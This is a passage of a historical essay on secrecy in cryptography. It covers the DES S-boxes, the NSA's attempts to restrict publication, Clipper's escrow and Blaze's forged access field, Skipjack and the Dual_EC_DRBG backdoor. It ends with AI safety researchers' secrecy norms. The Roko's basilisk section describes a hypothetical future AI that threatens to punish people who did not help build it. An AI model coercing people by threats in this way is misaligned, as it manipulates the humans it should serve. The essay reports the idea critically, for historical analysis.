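If *a* is 1100, *b* is 1010 and the key *k* is 0111, the S-box receives 1011 for one message and 1101 for the other. These differ by 0110, as *a* and *b* do. An S-box turns a given input difference into some output differences more often than others. The attacker can have many pairs of messages encrypted, find pairs that probably followed a predictable path through the cipher, and use them to deduce the key.

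IBM made such paths unlikely. For any input difference, no more than 8 of the 32 pairs of inputs to an S-box may give the same output difference, so each step of a path has a probability of at most 1/4. The designers also wanted a path to involve at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average, or about 19 over the 12 rounds that an attacker has to predict. If the steps are independent, the whole path has a probability of at most (1/4)¹⁹, or about one in 275 billion.

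Academics began to rediscover the technique in 1988, and it appeared in print in 1990. The best-known work was by Eli Biham and Shamir. Their attack on DES needed about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages, far fewer than the number of possible keys. But the attacker would have to choose all the messages, more than a thousand trillion bytes in total, and get the victim's own machine to encrypt them. Coppersmith considered this infeasible.

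DES therefore resisted a secret attack but was vulnerable to someone trying every key. Outsiders in 1977 could see that the key was short, but they could not tell whether the S-boxes were strong. Strong and weak S-boxes would both have looked like unexplained tables with signs of deliberate design, and the best way to test them was the technique that IBM and the NSA were hiding. Coppersmith had helped to design DES and admitted to strong opinions about it, but by 1994 anyone could check his account of the S-boxes. The check covers only this kind of attack, so it cannot rule out every trap door. It also doesn't settle who deserves the credit. Coppersmith describes the work as IBM's, while the National Research Council attributes some of the improvements to the NSA.

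The technique stayed secret from academics for at least 14 years, much longer than the five years that the Defense Science Board task force had guessed was typical. It is not known whether it also stayed secret from the Soviet Union. Other designers had to work without it, and Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that the designers of many later ciphers relied on rules of thumb with no theoretical justification. FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, was one of the first to be broken with the rediscovered technique. Because of the secrecy, suspicions of a trap door in DES also went unanswered for more than a decade, although IBM could have answered some of them quickly.

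### Meyer's letter

On the day Inman took over the NSA, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. Meyer warned that publishing research on encryption might break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which restricted the export of weapons, cryptographic devices and technical information about them. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

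The Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative, though he had been arguing for the same approach inside the agency. The academics could not have known whether he spoke for the NSA. Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who thought publication was legal. Schwartz said Stanford would defend Hellman, but if he lost, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you".

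Schwartz advised against letting Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig present their own work, because a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. At first they wanted to speak anyway, but they changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October 1977 they stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers, and nobody prosecuted him.

In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the regulations were unconstitutional to the extent that they kept scientists from publishing their own cryptographic ideas. The lawyers thought that a precisely drawn system of review, with proper safeguards, might be acceptable. The opinion was not public until the House Committee on Government Operations released it in 1980, so for nearly two years researchers worried about a rule that the government's lawyers considered invalid. Inman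 disagreed with the opinion and said it did not bind his agency.

### Secrecy orders

Patent law gave the government more control. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can have the Patent Office forbid inventors to disclose what they describe in a patent application. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that Davida could be fined $10,000 and imprisoned for two years if he disobeyed. The Patent Office did not tell him why it had issued the order, how long it would last, or how he could appeal.

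Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After widely reported protests, the government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

Inman called the Davida order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material had already appeared in print. He had approved the Nicolai order himself after his reviewers disagreed, on the principle that when in doubt "we should err on the side of national security". Judge Warren reasoned in much the same way about the hydrogen bomb article a year later. Inman also said that no secrecy order would have been possible if Davida had published in a journal. He meant this as a defence of the agency, but it also shows how poorly the law fitted its purpose, since inventors could avoid a secrecy order by publishing their ideas instead of applying for a patent.

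The NSA then required a board of senior staff to approve any new order. By 1980 the agency had only seven in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

### Adleman's grant

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American academic research, had helped pay for the work on RSA. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the NSA had reviewed Rivest's proposal without objecting, and complained in its internal history that the wording was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". This is a basic difficulty with reviewing research in advance, because even the applicant may not know what it will produce.

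In April 1977 two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation that a presidential directive gave their agency control over cryptographic work. The foundation had already checked and found no such directive covering research. One of the officials, Cecil Corry, then wrote to thank the foundation for agreeing to consider the security implications of grants. John Pasta, who ran the division concerned, told his superiors that he had agreed only to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of proposals.

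The dispute became public in August 1980, when the foundation told Adleman it would not pay for parts of his research, citing an "interagency matter". Inman telephoned the next day to offer NSA money instead. Adleman refused because he feared the agency might classify his results or cut off his funds if he resisted. He called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion between agencies".

That December the foundation funded Adleman after all, on the condition that he report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to these terms and negotiated milder ones for Rivest, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. Adleman's conditions went beyond self-censorship, since publishing early would have broken his grant agreement.

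### Inman's case for limits

Inman was the first NSA director to give a press interview, in 1978, and he made his case in a public speech the following January. He argued that academics might rediscover methods the NSA was using to break foreign governments' ciphers, and that those governments would then improve their ciphers. He also argued that academics might publish principles on which American equipment relied. This equipment often stayed in use for decades. Wallerstein reports that some machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the agency was designing others to last until 2030.

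Inman wanted powers like those in the Atomic Energy Act, but only over a small core of information. He thought the government should have to prove its case in court and compensate anyone it silenced. The NSA drafted a bill under which a board could have restricted sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, but it found no support.

Hellman accepted that secrecy had helped the Allies in the Second World War but thought circumstances had changed. He argued that only poorer countries still lacked secure equipment, and that they were acquiring it. He cited the historian David Kahn's estimate that the NSA could read just 4 percent of the messages it intercepted. The United States was also the most computerised country, so it had the most to lose from weak commercial encryption. Davida added that in computer science there was little difference between theory and application, because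 a cheap microprocessor could turn an abstract method into a working machine very quickly.

Neither man could check Inman's evidence. Inman told the House committee that another committee, with access to secrets, had seen documented cases of publications causing the loss of intelligence, but that he could not describe them in public. He also testified that academics had so far published nothing new to the government, and that his staff worried more about what the same people might find in ten years. Given what GCHQ and IBM had known, his claim about published work was largely true, so the agency was asking for limits mainly because of discoveries nobody had yet made in public.

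### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman's call for discussion led the American Council on Education, which represents universities, to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included Davida, Hellman, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. None of the academics sought a security clearance. The general counsel asked them to accept on faith that publication could sometimes endanger national security, and they agreed to treat this as a working hypothesis.

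The group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because it could not assess the need for secrecy. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary trial instead:

- Authors would send papers on certain subjects to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal.
- The NSA would define those subjects after consulting the scientific societies.
- It would return papers promptly, and explain any changes or delays it wanted "to the extent feasible".
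- A dissatisfied author could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
- Authors and journals could decline to take part, and could ignore the advice.

Breit's committee also had no legal power, but its reviewers were fellow physicists, and journals held papers back until the reviewers decided. The cryptographers sent their work to an intelligence agency with its own interest in the outcome, and journals kept considering the papers during the agency's review.

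Hellman voted for the voluntary review scheme. Davida alone voted against it and wrote a dissent opposing any restraints. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and that the scheme might become compulsory. Officials could also cite the group's report as evidence that academics accepted the need for controls. Congress never made review compulsory, so his main fear did not come true, but the NSA did not consider the voluntary scheme sufficient.

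By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in two. Wallerstein says both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction but doesn't say what the problems were. He also reports that the agency worried about a "blockbuster" paper escaping review. This was a reasonable concern, because even if 80 percent of authors took part, the most dangerous paper would have a one-in-five chance of never reaching the agency. Any paper that did reach it would already be with a journal's reviewers. Hellman later pointed out that researchers who faced restrictions on publishing would give "100 talks" before submitting a paper.

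### Why the review scheme faded

Accounts differ on how well the scheme worked. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) argues that it had failed and quotes a description of it as "all but officially ignored". That seems too harsh for the early years, since the field published fewer than 100 papers a year and 46 was a substantial share. The National Research Council wrote in 1996 that the procedure was still in effect, that the NSA had asked for few changes, and that the procedure seemed to have had no lasting chilling effect. Inman recalled that it lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. All three could be partly right if the procedure remained formally in effect after most researchers had stopped using it.

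Pierce also compares the cryptographers' voluntary scheme with earlier ones. American press censorship in the First World War largely failed because publications outside the scheme printed the same information. A Commerce Department effort in the 1950s to stop businesses sending unclassified strategic data abroad was no more successful. But compliance was generally good in the Second World War, when the Office of Censorship issued a short code listing the kinds of military information to withhold. Cryptographers had no war to make the danger obvious, and the NSA often could not explain what it wanted to protect.

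### The reports of 1980 and 1982 and the directive of 1985

The House committee investigated these disputes and reported in December 1980. It found no law or policy that gave the NSA control over cryptographic research, and "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born secret. It urged the NSF to reject any NSA role in its cryptography programme on security grounds. It also criticised the NSA for telling researchers, in effect, that it would rather they did not publish but could not say why. The committee warned that the NSA might lose the goodwill of researchers who sent it papers, because it treated almost all publication as undesirable.

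The National Academy of Sciences' 1982 review, which warned against "security through secrecy", recommended limiting the use of contract clauses to control scientific information. Wallerstein's study, an appendix to that review, explains why other fields might not be able to copy the cryptographers' scheme. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and problem papers were rare. The NSA also had the expertise to judge the papers, and few agencies had such expertise in other fields.

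In September 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which set a general policy for federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The government was to leave the results unrestricted as far as possible and classify any it needed to control. This ruled out many informal restrictions, but the directive made an exception for existing laws, so export controls could still threaten cryptographers.

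### What Inman and Hellman said later

Nearly four decades after the Cornell conference, Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage had been smaller than he feared. Foreign governments and companies adopted strong encryption more slowly than the NSA had expected: "You had a supply but no demand for it." His concern may still have been reasonable in 1977, but the slow adoption weakens the case for the controls he wanted. He had also come to share Hellman's worry about poorly protected commercial computers, and cited the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet. He said that if he faced the same decision again, he would want to know how quickly the academics could make their systems available to protect companies as well as the government.

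Hellman and Inman became friends, and Hellman did not gloat. He was troubled by how he had made his decision. At the height of the dispute he had thought, "Forget about what's right", and had been attracted by the chance to have a large effect on society. He recognised this later, while watching a documentary in which Manhattan Project physicists explained why they had kept working on the bomb after Germany's defeat. He thought that they, like him, had first decided what they wanted to do and then found reasons for it. He said that on reflection he would still have done most of what he did, but that "it could have been something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons".

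## The Clipper chip and its classified cipher

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary telephone calls with DES, the first such product from a large company for the mass market. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative, and that AT&T agreed to switch to it in return for a large government order. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the alternative, a chip called Clipper. It encrypted calls with Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. Under an arrangement called key escrow, government agents would hold a copy of the key built into every chip.

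Inman had wanted to slow the publication of strong ciphers, but by 1993 it was too late. *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (Landau, Kent and colleagues, 1994) reports that a software trade group had found 152 foreign products using DES. Clipper instead offered people a stronger cipher than DES if they accepted that the police could read their messages with legal authorisation. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) called the programme voluntary, but did not rule out restricting other encryption later.

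The government kept the Skipjack cipher classified mainly to protect the escrow system. Anyone who knew the cipher could have built a device that worked with Clipper telephones but gave the police no access.

### The access field

Each Clipper chip had a serial number and its own secret unit key. When the chip was made, officials split this key into two parts, each useless without the other. One part went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards, and the other to an office of the Treasury.

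At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a session key for that conversation only. Each chip then sent the other a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits);
- the session key, encrypted with the chip's unit key (80 bits);
- a checksum, a short number calculated from the session key and other data, which let the receiving chip test whether the field was genuine (16 bits).

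The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all compatible chips shared. Police who recorded a call could use the family key to read the serial number, then ask the two agencies for their parts of the unit key. The unit key decrypted the session key, which decrypted the call. To stop users from leaving the field out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a field with a correct checksum.

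Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested how well this worked. The NSA gave him a computer card with a similar chip and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish his results. In April 1994 he began circulating a paper on a serious weakness he had found, and in June the *New York Times* put the story on its front page.

The weakness was the 16-bit checksum. A receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could verify only the checksum, not the serial number or the encrypted session key. A random 128-bit string had a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of passing, so a sender could try random strings on their own card until it accepted one, which took about 65,000 tries on average. The other person's chip would accept the false field and decrypt the message as usual, but police who opened the field would find a meaningless serial number and a useless key.

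Each try took 38 milliseconds, so Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, estimated that a search would take about 42 minutes on average. That was too long to wait before a telephone call but might be acceptable for email or stored files. Sixty cards together could do it in under 45 seconds. He also described simpler methods for two people who both wanted to avoid the access field. He credited Ken Shirriff with suggesting, in an online post that January, that the checksum might be vulnerable.

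The attack did not help anyone read other people's messages. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average search time on one card to about five years, but to fit one, the designers would have had to shorten another part of the field or lengthen the whole field. NIST (1994) replied that the system had still met its "basic design objective". This was a fair defence for telephones, but the NSA had already ordered at least 22,000 of the computer cards. It is unclear whether the agency overlooked the weakness or knew about it and accepted it.

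### Five outside reviewers

Blaze could experiment with the access field, but he could not examine Skipjack. The White House had expected people to distrust a secret cipher and had promised to let respected outside experts study it and report publicly. According to *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993), NIST invited 11 experts, who would need security clearances and could not reveal how the cipher worked. Six declined, while Ernest Brickell, Dorothy Denning, Stephen Kent, David Maher and Walter Tuchman accepted.

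They met for three days in June 1993 and three in July, worked separately in between, and reported on 28 July. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, reached three conclusions:

- There was no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack by trying every key in the next 30 to 40 years.
- There was no significant risk that anyone would break it by a mathematical shortcut.
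- Its strength did not depend on keeping the cipher secret, although the government had other reasons to classify it.

Anyone could check the reasoning behind the first conclusion. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than DES's, so it had 2²⁴ times as many possible values. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, each extra bit adds 18 months of protection, and all 24 add 36 years. Trying every Skipjack key would therefore cost as much in 2029 as trying every DES key did in 1993.

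The second conclusion required trust, because it rested partly on evidence that the NSA had been careful, not just on evidence about the cipher. The reviewers admitted that they did not have the many years they would have needed to study Skipjack as thoroughly as the NSA had, or as other cryptographers had studied DES. They concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. Dozens of NSA staff had tried to break it, many of them for at least a year. The reviewers also ran some tests of their own on an NSA computer, with help from NSA staff, and Denning checked that differential cryptanalysis did not work.

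Many colleagues were not persuaded. Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a competing encryption system, said the reviewers were looking at only part of Clipper and that there were "a million other places" to interfere with it. He was right that the review was narrow, since the reviewers had left the access field for a later report. Blaze found a weakness in that field the following spring.

An unsigned comment on a mailing list, *technical review of the Slipjack algorithm*, asked whether any of the five reviewers were cryptanalysts, who specialise in breaking ciphers. At least Brickell had broken a well-known public-key system in the 1980s. A better reason for doubt was that the experts most suspicious of the NSA may have been the least willing to accept its conditions. Readers also could not repeat the work to check its findings. Landau and colleagues, whose panel included Denning and Kent, acknowledged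 that the review had been "limited in scope".

### What cryptographers found in 1998

The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998, after Clipper had failed. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues studied the cipher for several hours and had written up their first observations by the next day (*Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR*, 1998). Within a year, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir had an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds.

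The differential cryptanalysis that IBM had kept secret in the 1970s looks for differences between messages that occur unusually often, but the attack on Skipjack uses a difference that can never occur. Skipjack divides each block of a message into four 16-bit words. If two blocks differ only in the second word when they enter round 5, they cannot differ only in the first word when they leave round 28. Tracing the blocks forwards from round 5 shows that their fourth words must be identical after round 16, but tracing them backwards from a difference in only the first word after round 28 shows that their fourth words must be different at that same point.

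An attacker can use this to eliminate keys. They collect pairs of encrypted messages and rule out any key that would mean a pair had followed the impossible path. This eliminates about seven in eight of all possible keys, and the attacker then tries the rest.

The complete attack takes about as much work as 2⁷⁸ encryptions, so it is only four times faster than trying all 2⁸⁰ keys. It needs at least 17 billion messages of the attacker's choice and more than two million terabytes of memory. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, explain that it does not extend directly to all 32 rounds, because eliminating keys would then take longer than trying them all. They did not break the full cipher, so their result did not contradict the reviewers' conclusion about shortcuts.

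Still, the attack showed that Skipjack had a small safety margin, which the 1993 report had not mentioned. The researchers could also break the cipher in seconds on a personal computer if three of its 320 XOR operations were removed. In less than a year, public analysis gave users a much better idea of how close the cipher was to failing, though the 1993 reviewers can't fairly be blamed for missing a technique that nobody had yet published.

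### Distrust of the cipher and objections to escrow

Most of Clipper's critics would have objected even to a perfect cipher. Elon University's collection of predictions from the 1990s quotes two complaints from Whitfield Diffie. He said there was "no trusting secret mechanisms" from an organisation that spent most of its budget on spying. Publishing Skipjack would have answered that complaint but not his objection to escrow. He thought escrow was dreadful because it required someone to store secret keys for longer than users needed them, and a thief might steal them.

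Many people who wrote to the government made both complaints. NIST received 320 comments on the proposed standard, and nearly all those from companies and individuals opposed it. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) counted 15 industry organisations and 193 individuals who objected to the secret cipher, and 10 organisations and 199 individuals who worried that escrow might infringe people's rights. These figures are a poor guide to public opinion because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, had collected most of the comments, and many repeated its arguments.

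A Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans in March 1994 is a better guide. Elmer-DeWitt (1994), in *Who Should Keep the Keys?*, reports that two-thirds thought the privacy of phone calls was more important than preserving police wiretaps. When the pollsters told people about Clipper, 80% opposed it. The answers may have depended on how the pollsters described the chip. Most people probably had no opinion on the cipher itself, so the poll mainly measured feelings about government access.

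Defenders of escrow replied that nobody had to use Clipper, and that the records kept by the two agencies would make illegal wiretaps easier to discover. Critics doubted that criminals would choose a telephone the government could tap, and feared that officials would later ban the alternatives. Computer companies expected to lose foreign customers. A lobbyist for Apple said, "Industry is unanimous on this." A petition against the chip drew 45,000 signatures.

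NIST approved the standard anyway in February 1994, for voluntary use. It could not publish Skipjack to reassure people, because escrow depended on keeping the cipher secret. But NIST did not expect the secret to be safe from everyone. It cited estimates that the chip would withstand one to four years of attack by a specialised laboratory with $1–4 million to spend. A foreign intelligence agency could easily afford that, so in practice the secrecy was aimed at manufacturers and ordinary users.

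AT&T was the only company to make a complete product with Clipper. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even with a better checksum, because it required special hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free, and because a growing database of keys would have been an attractive target. The government tried other forms of escrow for several years and then gave up. NIST didn't propose withdrawing the standard until 2015, and SIIA (2015), the main software trade association, supported the proposal.

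Strong encryption did not quickly protect criminals in the way the police had warned it would. Blaze cites an official report that found encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it did not prevent the police from getting the evidence in any of the six. The figures predate messaging services encrypting most conversations by default, so they cannot settle the later arguments over police access.

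### The National Research Council's report

Officials often suggested that critics would change their minds if they could see the classified evidence. In 1996 a National Research Council committee considered whether this was a good reason to defer to the government. The 13 of its 16 members who had security clearances concluded that the debate over cryptography policy "can be carried out in a reasonable manner on an unclassified basis", though the committee accepted that classified material was often important in specific operations. *If you knew what we knew* (1996), a mailing-list post named after the officials' argument, quotes this conclusion.

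The public had to take the cleared members' word for this, as it had with the Skipjack reviewers. But the reviewers had asked people to rely on a finding they could not check, while the committee told people they could judge the policy for themselves. Some members also had little reason to play down the value of secret evidence. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* mentions Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the NSA, and Benjamin Civiletti, a former attorney general.

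The committee recommended that the government promote widespread use of cryptography, which was nearly the opposite of what Inman had asked for in 1979. It wanted to relax export controls but not abolish them.

### Bernstein and source code as speech

The export rules still treated encryption software as a weapon. In 1994 officials decided that anyone could export a cryptography textbook containing complete programs, but exporting the same programs on a disk required a licence. The distinction made little practical sense, since a foreign reader could type the programs in.

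Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, had written a short encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. When he asked the State Department in 1992, it told him he would need an arms export licence. He challenged the export rules in court in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

*Bernstein v. United States* depended on whether source code, the form in which people write and read programs, counts as speech under the US Constitution. The government argued that it was regulating what code does, since a computer can run a program whether or not anyone reads it. Bernstein argued that cryptographers use code to explain their ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The case was difficult because both descriptions are accurate. Years earlier, Davida had similarly observed that there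 was little difference between theory and application in computer science.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and later that year she ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. It objected that officials could refuse a licence without clear standards, a firm deadline or proper court review. In 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers had raised much the same objection to the rules.

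The appeals court then withdrew its decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Patel dismissed what remained of the lawsuit in 2003, after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's research. Like the *Progressive* case, the lawsuit ended without a final ruling from a higher court. But in 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code.

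### Dual_EC_DRBG

The government had announced its access to Clipper, but it hid its next known attempt at a back door in a published standard. In 2006 NIST approved four methods of generating random numbers, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. Encryption software uses random numbers to create keys, so an attacker who can predict those numbers does not need to break the cipher.

Dual_EC_DRBG used two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. The generator held a secret number *r*. It calculated *rQ*, which means *Q* added to itself *r* times, and released most of the result as its random output. It then calculated *rP* to obtain its next secret number. Nobody knew a practical way to calculate *r* from *rQ*.

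But whoever chose the points could have picked a number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*. That person could multiply an output by *d*:

*d*(*rQ*) = *r*(*dQ*) = *rP*.

This gives an attacker the generator's next secret number, and therefore all its later output. The generator held back 16 bits of each result, but the attacker could try all 65,536 possibilities, about as many tries as Blaze had needed to forge an access field.

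Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They did not accuse the NSA of knowing *d*, and no one could tell from the standard whether it did. NIST had followed Kerckhoffs's principle by publishing the whole method, but that was not enough because it had not published how the NSA chose the points. Many cryptographers avoided the generator, which was also slow, but the company RSA Security kept it as the default in a widely used software toolkit.

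In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents showed that the agency had a programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. The *Times* said that internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had planted the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST immediately advised people to stop using the generator and later removed it from the standard. That December Reuters reported that RSA Security had received $10 million under an NSA contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG its default generator. The company denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

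Nobody has published *d*, so the case against the NSA rests on the documents and on how well the design suits a back door. In 2015 the NSA's research director, Michael Wertheimer, called the agency's failure to drop support for the generator after 2007 "regrettable", but did not admit to a back door.

Others may have exploited the same design. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers discovered that someone had replaced the point *Q* in Juniper's version of the generator, presumably with one for which they knew the matching *d*. Clipper's critics had warned that outsiders might take over access built for the government, as seems to have happened here.

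The disclosures changed how cryptographers interpreted unexplained choices in American standards. The S-boxes in DES had looked suspicious in the 1970s but turned out to make the cipher stronger, so people could cite them as a reason to trust the NSA. After 2013 that argument was much less convincing. In 2014 outside experts including Ronald Rivest advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it would depend less on the NSA. Some developers turned to designs from outside the government, including Bernstein's. In January 2014 OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to control computers remotely, made his elliptic curve its preferred method of agreeing on keys.

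The NSA also found it harder to persuade other countries to accept its work. It published two ciphers, Simon and Speck, in 2013 and asked the International Organization for Standardization to approve them. Nobody had broken either cipher, but several national delegations said the agency had not explained its design choices well enough, and some cited Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2018 the organisation dropped both from its standard for lightweight block ciphers, which are meant for devices with little computing power.

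## How AI safety researchers adopted secrecy norms

Cryptographers learned to expect publication, but some AI safety researchers became more secretive. In the 2000s they mostly argued in public, on blogs and mailing lists. During the 2010s some began withholding results because they feared that an idea for making AI safe might also help someone make it more powerful.

### Bostrom's typology

In 2011, Bostrom gave AI safety researchers a vocabulary for information hazards, which he classified by the harm they do as well as by the form of the information. An enemy hazard arises when an opponent becomes stronger by learning something, while a development hazard arises when progress in a field gives people dangerous abilities, whether or not they are opponents. Szilard feared an enemy, so he could offer to share results with laboratories in Britain, France and Denmark. Researchers who see AI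 as a development hazard can share their results with fewer people, because a friendly laboratory could also build a dangerous system.

Bostrom discussed responses besides secrecy. People can do less research on a dangerous subject, or release more information when a partial account would do harm. He imagined a country that is far ahead in weapons but cannot keep its designs secret for more than one generation. Faster research would then mainly speed up its rivals, so the country might be safer if it slowed down. Another option was to give outsiders a say in which research to promote, since scholars tend to favour their own fields.

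### Roko's basilisk

The year before Bostrom's paper appeared, an attempt to suppress an idea went badly wrong on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the organisation that became MIRI, had founded the blog. In July 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known about the risks to humanity's future but had not given all they could to reduce them. Readers called the idea Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing the argument supposedly put people in danger.

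Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains the reasoning with two agents, Bob, an AI that does not exist yet, and Alice, who knows exactly how he will make decisions. If she knows he will punish her for not helping him, she has a reason to help now. Under the standard theory of rational choice, she can ignore the threat, because punishing her later cannot change what she did, so Bob gains nothing by it. But Yudkowsky had proposed a theory in which agents that can predict each other treat their choices as linked. This lets two copies of the same program cooperate when they would betray each other under the standard theory. Roko thought the same link might make Bob's threat work, and he concluded that nobody should build such an AI.

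Most commenters rejected the argument. Bob would still save effort by not carrying out the threat, and Alice could decide in advance to ignore blackmail. No human knows enough about a future AI to be in Alice's position anyway. Yudkowsky nevertheless called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years.

The ban made the idea famous. RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, became the main source on it, and *Slate* ran a 2014 article titled "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Many people concluded from the ban that LessWrong's users believed the argument, and the users could not correct them on their own site. Yudkowsky later said he had yelled at Roko "very foolishly". He had thought Roko's version was obviously wrong, but worried that someone might find a variant that worked.

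Yudkowsky's removal of Roko's basilisk is weak evidence about secrecy in general, because the idea was probably harmless and many people had already read it. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* pointed out that successful censorship leaves no trace. He said that a technology forum on Reddit had automatically removed posts about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Breit's committee's censorship was also harder to notice than Yudkowsky's, because it stopped papers before they appeared.

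### MIRI's private research

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Its executive director, Nate Soares, explained why in the *2018 Update* (2018).

MIRI worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It called much of this work "deconfusion", meaning learning to think clearly about problems nobody could yet state precisely. One earlier result, logical induction, showed how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone had proved them.

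Soares explained why such work might be dangerous by comparing it to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower bounds for each result, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes computing safer but no faster, and publishing it does no harm. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI did not know which of these its results would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out.

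Soares also argued that secrecy helped people think. Researchers who expected to publish had been shying away from ideas they had not yet checked for danger. They reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and assess the risk before it went further. He added that the early results were of little use to others and took time to explain. He compared them to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas into equations.

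MIRI expected its secrecy policy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and collaborate, and to deprive it of some outside criticism. Soares still thought the policy would speed up the research overall.

MIRI's policy resembled the born-secret doctrine in that a result was secret from the moment it existed, although no law enforced this. MIRI decided to withhold results before knowing what they were, unlike the physicists of 1940, who withheld particular measurements whose use they understood. MIRI feared helping others to build dangerous AI, which is a motive for self-censorship, but it also wanted to avoid the work of explaining its research, which is closer to the traditional secrecy of scientists who are not ready to publish.

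Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project had sought a new foundation for AI that did not depend on the methods behind modern machine learning. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the work. MIRI had continued to publish other research, but warned that these publications were not representative of its research as a whole.

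### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, less than three months after MIRI's announcement, OpenAI published a paper about its model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or abuse. GPT-2 continues a text by predicting the next word, and OpenAI had trained it on about eight million web pages. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, with size measured by the number of parameters, the values a model learns during training.

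| Date in 2019 | Version OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

Many machine learning researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work impossible to reproduce. Others suspected a publicity stunt, since newspapers were calling the AI too dangerous to release. Supporters replied that the field needed practice before it produced something more dangerous, and OpenAI described the decision as an experiment in responsible disclosure.

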